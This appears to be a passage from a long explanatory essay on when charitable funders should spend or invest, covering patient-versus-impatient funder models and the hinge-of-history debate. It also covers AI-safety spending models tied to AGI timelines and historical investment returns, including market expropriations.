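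The waste is easiest to see when both funders commit at the same time with equal budgets. The impatient funder doesn't care which of his 55 years he spends his last dollar in, but the patient funder values a dollar in year 55 nearly seven times as much as one at the start. She is indifferent between spending her last dollar in year 55 and in year 100, but he values the earlier dollar almost five times as much. Both would gain if he delayed some of his early spending until around year 55 and she moved some of her late spending forward to the same time. When funders can watch each other, the threat of ending cooperation can sustain such a bargain, but the theory doesn't guarantee that they will reach one.

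A laboratory experiment suggests that people can find bargains of this kind. In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, Agranov, Kim and Yariv had people with different discount rates play coordination games that could go on indefinitely. Even small differences in patience made failures to coordinate much rarer. When the differences were large, players often traded over time, with the impatient ones taking the higher payoffs at first and the patient ones taking them afterward. Because the players were dividing payoffs rather than funding a shared good, the experiment supports the idea of trading over time more than any particular switching date.

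In Trammell's 2020 paper, the patient funder can also pay her less patient partners to wait by subsidising their future spending. Her best strategy is often to invest everything until she can afford subsidies large enough to bring about the whole spending schedule she prefers. To make a funder who discounts at 4% a year behave like one who discounts at 0.5%, she has to add roughly 3.5 percentage points a year to the return on his fund. For a $1 billion fund, that costs about $35 million in the first year, far more than a small patient funder has.

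### What a small patient fund loses by spending early

Trammell measured the stakes by how much of her budget a patient funder would give up to follow her own plan instead of spending like everyone else. This amount approaches her whole budget as her share of total funding shrinks towards zero. A smaller fund has to wait longer, which gives the gap between the two discount rates more time to compound. If the budgets are equal, a dollar spent at the switching date does about 7 times as much good, by her standards, as a dollar spent at the start. If her fund is a thousandth of the size, it does about 2,600 times as much.

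An impatient newcomer among patient funders suffers no matching loss. The patient funders respond to his early spending by holding back their own money, so he barely changes the combined spending schedule and would pay almost nothing for the right to follow his own plan.

The multiple of 2,600 holds only if both discount rates stay constant for more than two centuries. If the patient funder's δ is 2% instead of 0.5%, because her fund is less safe than she thought, the multiple falls to about 45. Waiting still brings a large gain, but most of the original gain depends on a rate that the last section estimated only as between 0.5% and 2%.

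Trammell applied the result to laws that make charitable funds pay out a minimum share each year. A 5% payout would force the patient funder to spend faster than even the impatient one wants to. After 225 years, she would have about 1/75,000 of what the fund would hold if she had spent nothing. Her early grants also might not add much to current spending. Impatient funders who care about total spending would respond by saving a little more, so her money would in effect be added to theirs.

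The legal scholar Brian Galle asks what justifies public support for charities that restrict their own spending. American foundations and similar bodies hold about $1 trillion in investments. Their donors usually take a full tax deduction on the day they give, no matter when the money reaches a working charity, and the investments grow untaxed in the meantime. Trammell's result doesn't answer Galle's question, because Trammell measures the loss from a payout rule by the patient funder's standards. A government that discounts the future as its citizens do could accept Trammell's mathematics and keep the rule. The result gives a government a reason to drop the rule only if it thinks its citizens care too little about future generations.

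### Do people neglect their descendants?

Trammell's central premise is that people care too little about the future. This is partly ordinary impatience about their own futures, which pushes returns above cost growth. But in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Trammell said it was perhaps even more important that people discount their descendants' welfare relative to their own, which has the same effect.

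Land leases show how little buyers pay for the distant future. By Trammell's figures, a hundred-year lease costs about 90% of the price of owning the land outright, so ownership from 2126 onward costs about 10% of the full price, and ownership from 2226 onward about 1%. These prices imply that buyers discount future rents at a rate about 2.3 percentage points a year above the rents' growth rate. Some of that gap may come from fear that the land will be lost or taxed away, so the prices alone don't show why buyers value distant rents so little.

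Trammell considered an extreme case in which the patient funder eventually gives her money to typical investors in rich countries. If their incomes grow by 2% a year and her fund grows by 4.4%, then after 279 years they are 250 times richer and her fund is 165,000 times larger. Trammell calculated that her gift would then do more good than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people today. This assumes that η stays at 1 however rich people become, and that helping the worst off has no special priority. Many people would reject the second assumption, and nobody can test the first at 250 times today's incomes. Trammell offered the case as a lower bound on what waiting can achieve and didn't recommend the gift.

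Bouchard's "rational preference" argument against investing first is that poor people could invest the money themselves. If a donor gives them $10 billion now and they earn 7% a year on it, they will have $8.68 trillion in 2126, the same amount they would get if she invested it for a century first. If they would rather spend it on food or medicine, Bouchard takes this as evidence that spending helps them more. Bouchard tests this by asking whether the world's poorest would want a foundation to take half of their wealth and invest it for them for twenty years, which they would presumably refuse.

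Replying under the post, Trammell said that we should do what is best for people and their descendants, which means being more patient than they would like to be. This implies only that, until patient funders hold a large share of the money meant for those people, there is probably some later date at which giving would do more good than giving today. That date need not be a hundred years away, and the claim allows for a real risk of expropriation every year.

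Bouchard's two options are equal only if the recipients leave the money untouched for a century. If a family receives $1,000, invests it at 7% and spends 4% of its wealth each year, the great-grandchildren will have roughly $15,000 after a hundred years, whereas an untouched fund would have about $868,000. The commenter groundsloth pointed out in the discussion that most of the people a patient fund would help don't exist yet, and that if the donor gives to their ancestors, the ancestors will spend much of the money. Bouchard suggested giving 10,000 people $1 million each, so that they could afford to invest. But they would still decide how much to leave behind, and on Trammell's premise they would leave too little.

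The thought experiment about taking half of poor people's wealth can't settle this. They would refuse, but their refusal would reflect how much they care about their descendants, which is what is in dispute. Many people would also think it wrong to take wealth that already belongs to poor people, even if doing so did more good.

Trammell's premise also has a weakness when the recipients are very poor. The inference from interest rates works for people who can invest at those rates, but the poorest mostly can't. A hungry person who expects to be better off in ten years has good reason to want the money now, even if she cares about every year of her life equally. She may also have better uses for it than the stock market. Another commenter, David T, cited trials of cash transfers in which replacing a thatched roof with a tin one returned at least 19% a year. groundsloth replied with an argument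 close to Christiano's, that such high returns don't last, and added that children in poor countries inherit only part of their parents' gains in income.

So Bouchard's argument is strong against a donor who would make poor people wait for twenty years, since she would mostly be overruling the people she means to help about their own lives. It is much weaker against one who would wait for a century, because her choice is then between different people. It doesn't apply at all where the beneficiaries can't own anything. A commenter called Jason gave the example of a donor who wants to move dogs out of shelters and into homes. (Bouchard's other main argument, that saving a life will cost far more in a century, concerns cost growth and doesn't depend on whose preferences count.)

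Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, argues that closeness in time always strengthens certain moral duties, including the duty to save people. This goes further than allowing parents to favour their own children, because even a stranger could put people alive today first. Lloyd acknowledges that almost all other moral philosophers reject the view without much consideration. If Lloyd is right, though, part of what Trammell treats as an error in the interest rate is justified, and the patient funder's δ should be higher.

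### The patient end up with the wealth

Around 1980, economists showed that when people differ in patience, the most patient can eventually own all of a society's wealth because they consume less and invest more. If two groups start with equal wealth and earn the same return, but one spends 4% of its wealth a year and the other spends 0.5%, the more patient group owns 85% of their combined wealth after 50 years and 97% after a century.

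This changes the patient funder's own calculation. Patient people lend to impatient ones, and as they come to hold most of the capital, interest rates fall towards a level that reflects their patience, and the advantage of waiting disappears. The effect is negligible for a small fund, but it matters for a plan to acquire a large part of the world's wealth over a thousand years.

Howie Lempel, one of the interviewers in Wiblin and colleagues, asked Trammell whether a patient group with narrow values might come to control much of the world. Trammell agreed that this was a risk for everyone who didn't share those values. He took it as a reason for people of all outlooks to save, because those who don't save leave the future to those who do. This advice makes sense for each group separately, but if every group follows it, their relative positions will stay the same and each will spend less on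 present needs.

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect the same process to become much stronger if AI automates all work. People who live on wages would then have little to save, and the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors might end up owning almost everything, a problem to which Trammell and Patel see no obvious solution. They think the rich pull ahead partly by saving more but mainly by earning higher returns. Trammell's funding model leaves out this second advantage because it gives everyone the same return.

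Bouchard puts the chance that governments would ban patient foundations at about 100% if they tried to accumulate as much as simple extrapolation implies. That figure is a guess, but the model is wrong to keep δP the same whether a fund has $1 million or $76 billion. A fund that owns a tenth of a country's wealth is surely more likely to face confiscation than one that nobody has heard of. If the patient funder expects δP to rise from 0.5% to 2% once her fund is conspicuous, she should start spending sooner and keep the fund smaller.

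## Models in which the best moment to spend may pass

In steady conditions a patient funder can always wait another year, because no year is a better time to spend than any other. But if there are influential times, when a given amount of resources can change the long-run future unusually much, a funder who saves through them misses the opportunity. Spending heavily just before such a period also leaves the funder with little to use during it.

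In the single-funder model, the best spending rate can depend heavily on when the best opportunities occur. If η is 1 and δ is 1%, the best steady spending rate is 1% a year. Suppose that for one decade a dollar does 20 times as much good as at any other time. If that decade begins in 20 years, the funder should spend about 0.4% of her fund a year until then and keep 63% of her budget, in present value, for the decade. If it is beginning now, she should spend 7.1% of her fund this year. If it has just ended, she should go back to 1%. The values of r, c, δ and η are the same in all three cases, so she cannot tell which case she is in by estimating them.

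### Is this the most influential time?

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought we live during "the hinge of history", when our choices may decide whether humanity survives. MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, had the impression that many people who care most about the long-run future put the chance of something like this above 30%. He thought that was far too high, and gave his full argument in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020). He measured how influential a time is by the expected good one can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it.

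Two views of history would make the present a hinge. In one, from the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity has invented weapons that could destroy it but has not yet learned to control them. In the other, which MacAskill associates with the early AI-risk writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a superintelligent AI will soon determine which values govern the rest of the future.

MacAskill's first argument starts from the number of people who may yet live, which could be a trillion trillion if civilisation settles even a small part of the galaxy. Before looking at any evidence, he reasons, we should treat ourselves as a random sample of all these people. The chance of being among the million most influential is then one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it is still one in 100 million, and raising that to one in ten would take evidence that favours the claim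 by a factor of about ten million. A randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance provides a factor of about three. Since the case for a hinge rests on informal arguments, MacAskill thinks it more likely that the reasoning has gone wrong, just as someone who deals a pack in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it. He adds that people overrate the events around them. The Chinese statesman Li Si told his ruler that their own time was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". (He had a point, since the ruler went on to unify China.)

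A funder can't send money a million years ahead, so she only needs to compare the present with times that her fund might reach. MacAskill accepts this and also considers the claim that the present is the most influential time in the next 1,000 years, which he still finds unlikely. But this claim needs far less evidence than one about a million years. If each of the next ten centuries is equally likely to be the most influential, this century starts at 10%, and evidence nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false would raise that to 50%. For a single decade out of a hundred, the evidence would have to be 99 times as likely. Informal arguments might be strong enough for the century, but probably not for the decade.

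MacAskill's second argument is inductive. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in witches who could summon storms, thought slavery was natural and knew of almost no way to affect the distant future. That person would have done better to pass money on to us than to spend it. Even a donor in 1970 had never heard of nuclear winter, an idea from the 1980s. If influence has risen with scientific and moral knowledge, and knowledge keeps growing, then later people will probably be more influential than we are. He doesn't think this means waiting forever, because learning will eventually slow down.

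MacAskill also takes seriously some of the evidence that the present is unusually influential, especially the speed of economic growth. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy, so the present growth rate can't last. Fast growth brings dangerous inventions sooner, so periods of fast growth are likely to matter. MacAskill concludes that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but he sees little reason to single out people alive today.

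Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replied that the first argument addresses a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit's hinge is a time when human survival is in doubt, whereas MacAskill's version assumes that humanity survives and spreads to the stars. Anyone who knew MacAskill's version to be true would have no reason to worry about extinction this century. The obvious fix is to assume only that the expected number of future people is huge, but this changes the prior. If N is the number of people still to live, in millions, the chance of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/N, which can be vastly larger than 1 divided by the average of N. If there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, the chance of being among the million most influential is at least one in 77,000, about 13 trillion times MacAskill's figure.

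This correction matters less for the timing of gifts than it seems to. The prior rises because there may be nobody left to receive a saved fund, but patient funders already count that chance in δ, as does MacAskill. So Mogensen removes the tiny prior without showing that direct spending is unusually effective today.

Mogensen's criticism of the inductive argument is more damaging. MacAskill counts winning over more altruists as investment, yet treats the chance to shape religious values in 1600 as a possible example of influential direct spending. If investment means any spending for the sake of distant results, then everything done for the long-run future is investment, and no direct spending on that future is left to compare it with. Mogensen also points out that a funder today needs to know how the effectiveness of spending differs from that of investing. If both have become more effective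 at the same pace, the historical trend gives her no reason to prefer investing. In the terms of the steady models, growing knowledge acts like a negative c, which she still has to weigh against r and δ.

By 2025 MacAskill had largely changed his mind about whether the present is special. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that since 2017 he had informally compared two ways of predicting the world: assuming that broad historical trends will continue, and reasoning in detail about what drives a particular change. He said detailed reasoning had done better on COVID-19, solar power and AI. He also thought the next five to ten years were special because AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), part of the same shift, argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress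 in a few years.

MacAskill admitted that superforecasters, people with the best forecasting records, mostly disagreed with him, but later evidence has favoured his view. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most.

### When spending is a kind of investment

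The problem Mogensen found in separating spending from investment also affects practical advice. Longtermists think that the most important effects of our actions lie in the far future. Some are "urgent" and expect critical moments within a few decades, while others are "patient". Many longtermists had assumed that the patient ones should save more of their money, but around 2020 the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt used a similar point to argue against this.

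Cotton-Barratt replied that most longtermist grants are already investments. They pay for research, training, books and new groups, in the hope of bringing more people and money to the same aims. He thought that over the previous 20 years they had far outperformed the stock market, and guessed that in 2070 only a small part of longtermists' resources would be money that had sat in financial investments since 2020. So a patient longtermist should save only if the best grant she can find has a lower return than the market.

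Patience affects which grants look best. A patient longtermist can fund voting reform, better education or work against corruption, which might return ten times the resources in 20 years or a thousand times in 60, about 12% a year either way. An urgent longtermist can't wait that long and may want money available for a crisis. Cotton-Barratt ended up slightly more in favour of saving by urgent longtermists than by patient ones, the reverse of the usual view.

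One reader considered whether Christiano's argument about gifts to the poor also applies here, so that a funder who gives early would lose a year of market returns, but decided that the cases differ. The gains from a cash gift spread to ordinary people, who spend and save as usual, while the gains from recruiting longtermists stay with people who share the funder's aims and can buy shares themselves once recruitment slows. This works only if the recruits keep those aims and use the gains well. Cotton-Barratt agreed that resources should count for less if they are directed less well than the funder would direct them, and he was unsure how many recruits would meet that standard.

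### A deadline in two periods

A deadline is the extreme case of a limited time to spend, since money left over afterwards does nothing for the original purpose. The deadline that funders have modelled most is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. Safety research done before AGI arrives may decide whether it goes well, and nobody knows when that will be.

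Suppose a funder has $100 million for AI safety, which will grow by 50% if she invests it for ten years. She can spend now or at the end of the ten years, but there is a probability p that AGI arrives in between and makes her savings useless. Research adds up, so if AGI comes late, both rounds of spending count. Each doubling of the total adds the same amount of good. If she spends a share x now, the expected good is

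p × ln(x) + (1 − p) × ln(x + 1.5(1 − x)),

and the best share is x = 3p. She should save everything if AGI is certain to come late, spend 30% now if the chance of an early arrival is 10%, 60% if it is 20%, and everything once it reaches one in three. A fairly small chance is enough because a saved dollar gains only 50 cents if AGI is late and loses its whole value if AGI is early. If money doubled in ten years instead, the best share would be 2p.

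The answer changes if AGI gives some warning. Suppose the funder can use a fraction f of her savings to good effect in the last months. The best share to spend now becomes 3p − (1 − p) × f/(1 − f). With p at 20%, it falls from 60% to 33% if f is a quarter, and to zero if f is a half. Her view of what money can do at the last minute therefore matters as much as her view of the date. (MacAskill and Davidson go further and deny that AGI is a deadline for money at all.)

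Solving the problem may also require a minimum amount of research spending. If that minimum is $120 million, she can't reach it today, so she should save at least 40% of the fund and accept failure if AGI comes early. If it is $80 million, she should spend that now and succeed whether AGI comes early or late.

### Saving until the date comes near

Dickens (2021) worked out a longer version in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, in which all AI safety donors act as one and choose a budget every decade for 200 years. The date of AGI and the amount of research needed are both unknown, and each follows a log-normal distribution in which the true figure is as likely to be more than double the median as less than half of it. If donors have funded enough research when AGI arrives, they get a benefit equal to the logarithm of their remaining money, and if they haven't, everyone dies.

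If the median date for AGI is 2050, the best plan is to save everything while AGI is very unlikely, then spend about 3% of capital a year within a few decades of the median. If the median is 100 years away, donors should spend nothing for 50 years and about 1% a year after that. If it is only ten years away, they should spend 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% a year afterwards if AGI hasn't arrived. Spending slows after the median because, under this distribution, the longer AGI takes to arrive, the longer the expected remaining wait.

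The rates are low largely because Dickens placed value on leftover money. The commenter William Kiely objected that once a friendly AGI exists, the size of a charitable fund hardly matters compared with having avoided extinction. Dickens replied that an earlier draft counted only the chance of survival. Spending in that draft followed the same pattern but was much higher each decade, and in some conditions the whole remaining budget was spent at one point. He changed the model because heavy spending is too easy to justify when money has no other use. Kiely's version seems closer to what an AI safety donor wants, so the 3% is better read as a low estimate.

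Dickens also applied the model to people instead of money. Suppose the field has 1% of the researchers it probably needs, recruitment and training return 20% a year, and the median date is 2050. The field should then do no direct research before 2050, only recruitment and training, because a return that high outweighs a substantial risk of being too late.

### Money, research and influence

The most detailed model of this kind is by Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. They also treat the whole field as one funder, who starts with $4 billion and divides her spending between research and influence over the companies that develop AI. In simplified form, and with their own best guesses, three quantities change each year as follows:

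- money grows by the rate of return, minus whatever the funder spends;
- research grows by (research spending)^0.3, minus 3% of the existing stock as old work becomes irrelevant;
- influence grows by (influence spending)^0.2 × (existing influence)^0.3 × k, minus 25% of the existing stock as other developers gain ground.

The exponents mean that doubling a year's spending produces 23% more research or 15% more influence, for an η of 0.7 or 0.8 respectively. The factor k is how much influence a given sum buys compared with 2015. Cook and Corlouer put it at 0.6 in 2022 and expected it to fall to 0.02 as governments and rival companies joined the competition, so it is better to buy influence early.

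The model combines research and influence into a single measure of preparedness. As preparedness grows, the probability that AGI goes well rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as it nears certainty. For every future year, the model multiplies this probability by the chance that AGI arrives in that year and by a discount of 2% a year for other catastrophes. A computer then searches for the spending plan with the highest total across all years. The model has about 40 inputs, and the search does not always find the best plan.

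The table gives the average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets are the gain in the discounted chance of success compared with spending a constant 4% a year. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean a 25%, 10% or 4% chance that AGI would have gone well if it had arrived in 2022.

| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
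| Easy | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12%) | 8% (+6%) | about 5% (+2%) |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that the field should spend at least 5% of its capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that it was spending at most 3%. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021, out of roughly $3 billion that it might eventually devote to the problem. The recommended spending did 5–15% better than spending only the investment growth and keeping the capital constant.

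The steep fall along the "hard" row has the same cause as the threshold in the two-period example. If success is unlikely and AGI is probably distant, a funder does best to save until she can afford to reach the steep part of the curve. If AGI is probably close, saving up does not help, and she should spend quickly. The gains are also smallest in the hard cases, because no plan achieves much in them.

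When Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at random, the best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year, and the best plan with one change of rate was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates are much lower than most of those in the table but still above what the field was spending. In a second model, the funder draws on a stock of skills, people and trust that at first grows by 40% a year. If the median date is 2040 or later, she should use no more than about 3% of the stock a year on direct work, because what she leaves unused grows so fast.

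Some of the inputs went out of date almost immediately. Cook and Corlouer put the wealth of effective altruist donors at $32 billion, but more than half of it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the following month. They also assumed that this wealth was growing by 20% a year. In their tests, a smaller fund or slower growth lowers the best spending rate, while earlier AGI raises it.

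Trammell found a more basic mistake in a variant with a "fire alarm", a short period in which funders know that AGI is imminent and can spend some of their savings. Cook and Corlouer had reported that being able to spend 10% of the money over six months would raise the objective by 36%, and 20% over a year would raise it by 56%. Oddly, the alarm also made it best to spend faster beforehand. Cook and Corlouer meant last-minute research to have lower returns, so they gave it an exponent of 0.05 instead of 0.3. But whether a lower exponent reduces returns depends on the unit of money. If the unit is a million dollars, spending $100 million yields 4.0 units of research at the normal exponent and 1.3 at the emergency one. If the unit is a billion dollars, the same sum yields 0.5 and 0.9, so emergency research looks more productive.

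Cook acknowledged the problem and said he had not computed corrected results, so the figures of 36% and 56% should be ignored. The table doesn't depend on them, because Cook and Corlouer left the alarm out of their main results. Trammell still thought the model had mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable, though he considered it a good starting point for others.

He also questioned the assumption of a single funder. Someone who controls only part of the field's budget has to consider how the other funders will respond, as in his own model of patient and impatient donors, and may do best to hold back while they spend. Cook replied that AI safety funders have similar enough goals to be treated as a single funder. If Cook is right, 5% or more is a target for the whole field, and a small donor who thinks the others are spending too slowly should give much faster than that.

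### One donor and an unknown date

A donor who had put a windfall from a technology company into a donor-advised fund later built a simpler model for that case. The effects of early gifts can compound, while later gifts benefit from better information. Not knowing which matters more, the donor would like to give equal amounts each year until AI transforms the world and money stops mattering. If that were certain to happen in five years, the donor would give 20% of the starting sum each year. If it were certain to happen in ten, the donor would give 10%. With even odds, the donor splits the fund in half and follows both plans, giving 15% a year for five years and then 5% a year for another five.

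With a full range of possible dates, the donor calculates the gift in any year by dividing the probability of each remaining date by the number of years until it, then adding the results. The donor compared a log-normal distribution with a Pareto distribution, which gives very late dates more weight and here rules out any date in the first three years. Both had a median of seven years, and both led to a first gift of around 20% and smaller ones after that, though the gifts shrank faster with the Pareto distribution. The choice of distribution therefore matters little for this year's gift, at least for a donor who updates the forecast every year. But the donor's model assumes equal instalments and leaves out investment returns, while in the two-period example the best split depends on how fast money grows.

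AGI can act as a deadline for other causes as well. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* applies this reasoning to donors who want to help people alive today. If a programme's benefits arrive over decades and stop mattering after AGI, donors should discount them further for the chance of AGI and move some money to programmes that help quickly.

### The dates behind the rates

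Most of these rates rest on old forecasts. Dickens took his median of 2050 from surveys of the time, and Cook and Corlouer treated 2030 as the early case. In a follow-up to their work, Cook used a median of 2039 from Metaculus, a forecasting website. By early 2026, Metaculus's forecast date for the first general AI system was August 2032. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. They count an automated coder as having arrived when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work.

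Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of AGI forecasts, cites a panel of experts and superforecasters whose median forecast in spring 2026 was 2050. Part of the gap comes from the panel's definition of AGI, which was AI that outperforms the top 10% of specialists on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's date probably deserves less weight than the others, because superforecasters and experts have lagged far behind events in Todd's scoring.

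A funder who accepts the Metaculus date has less than six years until the median, compared with eight in Cook and Corlouer's early case. If her money becomes useless at AGI, their model implies spending at least 25% a year, and the instalment rule gives about 25%. Dickens's model gives only about 5%, mainly because money left over still has value in that model. If she accepts 2050 instead, Cook and Corlouer's model gives roughly 5–15%, the instalment rule about 6%, and Dickens's model at most 3%.

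Cook's follow-up also estimated how much a funder would gain from better forecasts. If she went from being certain of a 2027 median for AGI to being certain of a 2039 median, or the reverse, and changed her plan accordingly, she would gain 20% or 35%, depending on the direction. Moving from 40% to 60% confidence in one of the two dates would hardly change the best plan. So a funder who is already unsure would gain little from slightly better forecasts, and more from working out what her money could still buy once AGI arrives.

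## Records of investment returns and of lost fortunes

Many of the examples above assume that a fund earns about 5% a year after inflation. Shares around the world have returned roughly that since 1900. Investors in some countries earned far less, and in Russia and China they lost everything.

### What investments have paid since 1900

The standard record of long-run returns covers shares, government bonds and short-term government debt (bills) in 35 markets, 21 of which have unbroken histories from 1900. It assumes that investors reinvest every dividend and pay no fees or taxes. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026), in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, find that a dollar invested in American shares in 1900 grew to 3,296 times its original purchasing power by the end of 2025, a return of 6.6% a year after inflation. American government bonds returned 1.6% and bills 0.5%. Shares returned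 more than bonds and bills in all 21 countries with unbroken histories.

American shares did unusually well. Shares in the rest of the world returned 4.3% a year over the 124 years to 2023, about two percentage points less, according to Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2024), in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2024*. An investor who bought only American shares therefore ended up with more than twelve times as much money as one who bought only shares elsewhere. Among countries with unbroken records, returns ranged from about 1% a year in Austria to about 7% in South Africa, the best performer according to Daily Investor's *South Africa has the best-performing stock market in the world*. Over a century, $1,000 grows to about $2,700 at 1% a year and $868,000 at 7%.

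Average returns also depend on the starting date. Global shares have returned 7.0% a year since 1950, but only 3.5% since 2000, according to Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2025) in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2025*. At the launch of the 2026 edition, Marsh projected that today's children would see returns of 4.2% a year on shares and 3.4% on a mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds, the trade publication Investment Officer reported.

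The table shows what $1,000 would become after a century at these rates. The last column compares the result with a world economy that grows by 3% a year, so a figure below 1 means the money has shrunk relative to the economy.

| Investment | Yearly return after inflation | $1,000 after 100 years | Growth relative to the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| American shares, 1900–2025 | 6.6% | $597,000 | 31 times |
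| Shares worldwide, 1900–2022 | 5.0% | $132,000 | 6.8 times |
| Shares outside the US, 1900–2023 | 4.3% | $67,000 | 3.5 times |
| Shares worldwide, projected | 4.2% | $61,000 | 3.2 times |
| 60% shares and 40% bonds, projected | 3.4% | $28,000 | 1.5 times |
| American government bonds, 1900–2025 | 1.6% | $4,900 | 0.25 times |
| American bills, 1900–2025 | 0.5% | $1,600 | 0.09 times |

These are compound rates, which are lower than the return in an average year. A fund that gains 50% one year and loses 50% the next has an average return of zero but has lost a quarter of its money. American shares returned 8.5% in an average year, and compounding that figure for a century would turn $1,000 into about $3.5 million, instead of the $597,000 given by the compound rate. A funder with η at 1 should use the compound rate, because she values each doubling of her money equally.

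*The Rate of Return on Everything, 1870–2015* (Jordà, Knoll and colleagues, 2019) added housing to the record for 16 advanced economies. Housing and shares both returned an average of about 7% a year after inflation, but housing returns varied only about half as much. The return on wealth as a whole was roughly twice the rate of economic growth. Housing looks like the better investment on these figures, but a charitable fund would have trouble earning such returns because it would have to manage thousands of buildings in many countries, and land is the easiest kind of wealth for a government to find and tax.

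### Why growth matters as much as the return

A fund that grows by 5% a year while the world economy grows by 3% controls a rising share of the world's resources. If the fund grows by 2%, its share falls even though it has more money every year. The right benchmark for a fund's growth depends on what the funder wants to buy. The cost of helping one person tends to rise with income per head, which grows more slowly than the whole economy because the population grows too. The cost of influencing elections, laws or a new technology probably rises with the budgets of everyone else trying to influence them, which tend to grow with the whole economy.

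Suppose a fund returns 5% a year, faces a 1% yearly chance of total loss and pays out nothing, while the world economy grows by 3% a year. If the fund survives a century, it will have 131.5 times its original money. The economy will be 19.2 times larger, so the fund will have grown 6.8-fold relative to it. But the fund's chance of surviving that long is 0.99^100, or 37%, so its expected growth relative to the economy is 37% of 6.8, or 2.5-fold. A funder who spread the money over many funds with independent risks could be fairly sure of a result close to that.

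That result depends on a yearly margin of only 0.9%, since 1.05 × 0.99 / 1.03 is about 1.009. If fees and administration take one percentage point of the return, the expected result falls to 0.96, so the fund is expected to shrink relative to the economy. With the projected return of 4.2% and no costs, the expected result is 1.2.

Spending slows a fund's growth just as costs do. A fund that earns 5% and pays out 5% keeps its purchasing power forever, but after a century it is about a nineteenth of its original size relative to the economy. To keep pace with the economy, it could pay out only about 2% a year, even with no risk of loss.

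No fund can outgrow the economy indefinitely. World output is roughly $115 trillion a year, and a $1 billion fund growing two percentage points a year faster than the economy would equal annual world output in about 600 years. Investors as a group don't outgrow the economy because they spend much of what they earn, and a patient funder relies on them continuing to do so.

### Markets that failed

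Survivorship bias is the error of judging an investment only by the cases that lasted. CBS News reported that the early version of the Dimson database covered 19 countries, which made up about 89% of the world stock market in 1900. It left out Russia and China, among other markets. Russia had 5.9% of the world's share value at the end of 1899, and China had 0.3%. Investors lost everything in Russia after the revolution of 1917 and in China in 1949. Dimson and colleagues later added both countries, and their world index now counts each as a total loss.

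Correcting for those losses changes the world return very little, since losing 6% of a portfolio once in 126 years lowers the annual return by about 0.05 percentage points. Treating the most successful country's history as normal, which Dimson and colleagues call success bias, causes a larger error. Britain was the largest market in 1900, with 24% of world share value, and now has less than 4%. The United States rose from 15% to about 62%. An investor in 1900 had no reliable way to know which country would do best, and using the American return instead of the world return makes a century of waiting look about 4.5 times as profitable.

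Philippe Jorion and William Goetzmann made a similar point in 1999 with share prices from 39 markets, many with interrupted histories. Between 1921 and 1996, American prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, the most of any country, while the median for the others was 0.8%. These figures leave out dividends, so investors everywhere earned more than this.

Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2021), in *Stocks for the Long Run?*, estimated how often an investor in one country would lose money over 30 years. They gathered about 2,700 years of returns from 39 developed countries, including periods of war, hyperinflation and closed stock exchanges. To avoid choosing winners with hindsight, they included each country only from the date it would have counted as developed at the time. They bootstrapped this history, drawing from it at random to build many artificial 30-year periods.

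One dollar became less than $0.47 in the worst 5% of these 30-year periods and more than $23.30 in the best 5%. The chance of losing to inflation was 12.1%, compared with 1.2% when the same calculation used only American data. Japan had the world's largest stock market at the end of 1989, and its shares lost 21% of their real value over the next 30 years. Based on American data alone, the chance of a result that bad would be 0.5%.

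The 12.1% applies to someone who holds shares in only one country. A patient fund can hold shares from around the world, and the records of the two world wars suggest that this removes much of the danger. From 1939 to 1948, shares lost 96% of their real value in Japan and 88% in Germany, but gained 22% in the United States, and the world index fell by only 12%.

Between 1949 and 1959, German shares returned 4,373% and Japanese shares 1,565%. An investor who had held German shares through the war since 1939 ended with about five times the original money, while one who had held Japanese shares had only about two-thirds of it. A trust that had to sell shares every year to pay its grants could not have achieved either result.

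Government bonds have also lost much of their value during wars and inflations. The world bond index lost 45% of its real value in the First World War and 46% between 1939 and 1948, and the German hyperinflation of 1922–23 wiped out bondholders. They were owed a fixed number of marks, whereas shareholders owned buildings and machines, which may regain their value after a war or an inflation.

### How often whole markets are seized

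The yearly chance of market-wide expropriation is roughly 0.07% to 0.11%, judging from the 23 markets that Dimson and colleagues follow from 1900. Those markets were open for about 2,780 market-years, excluding the decades when Russia and China had no stock market. Investors lost everything in two cases, or three if one counts Russia in 2022, when foreign shareholders could not sell.

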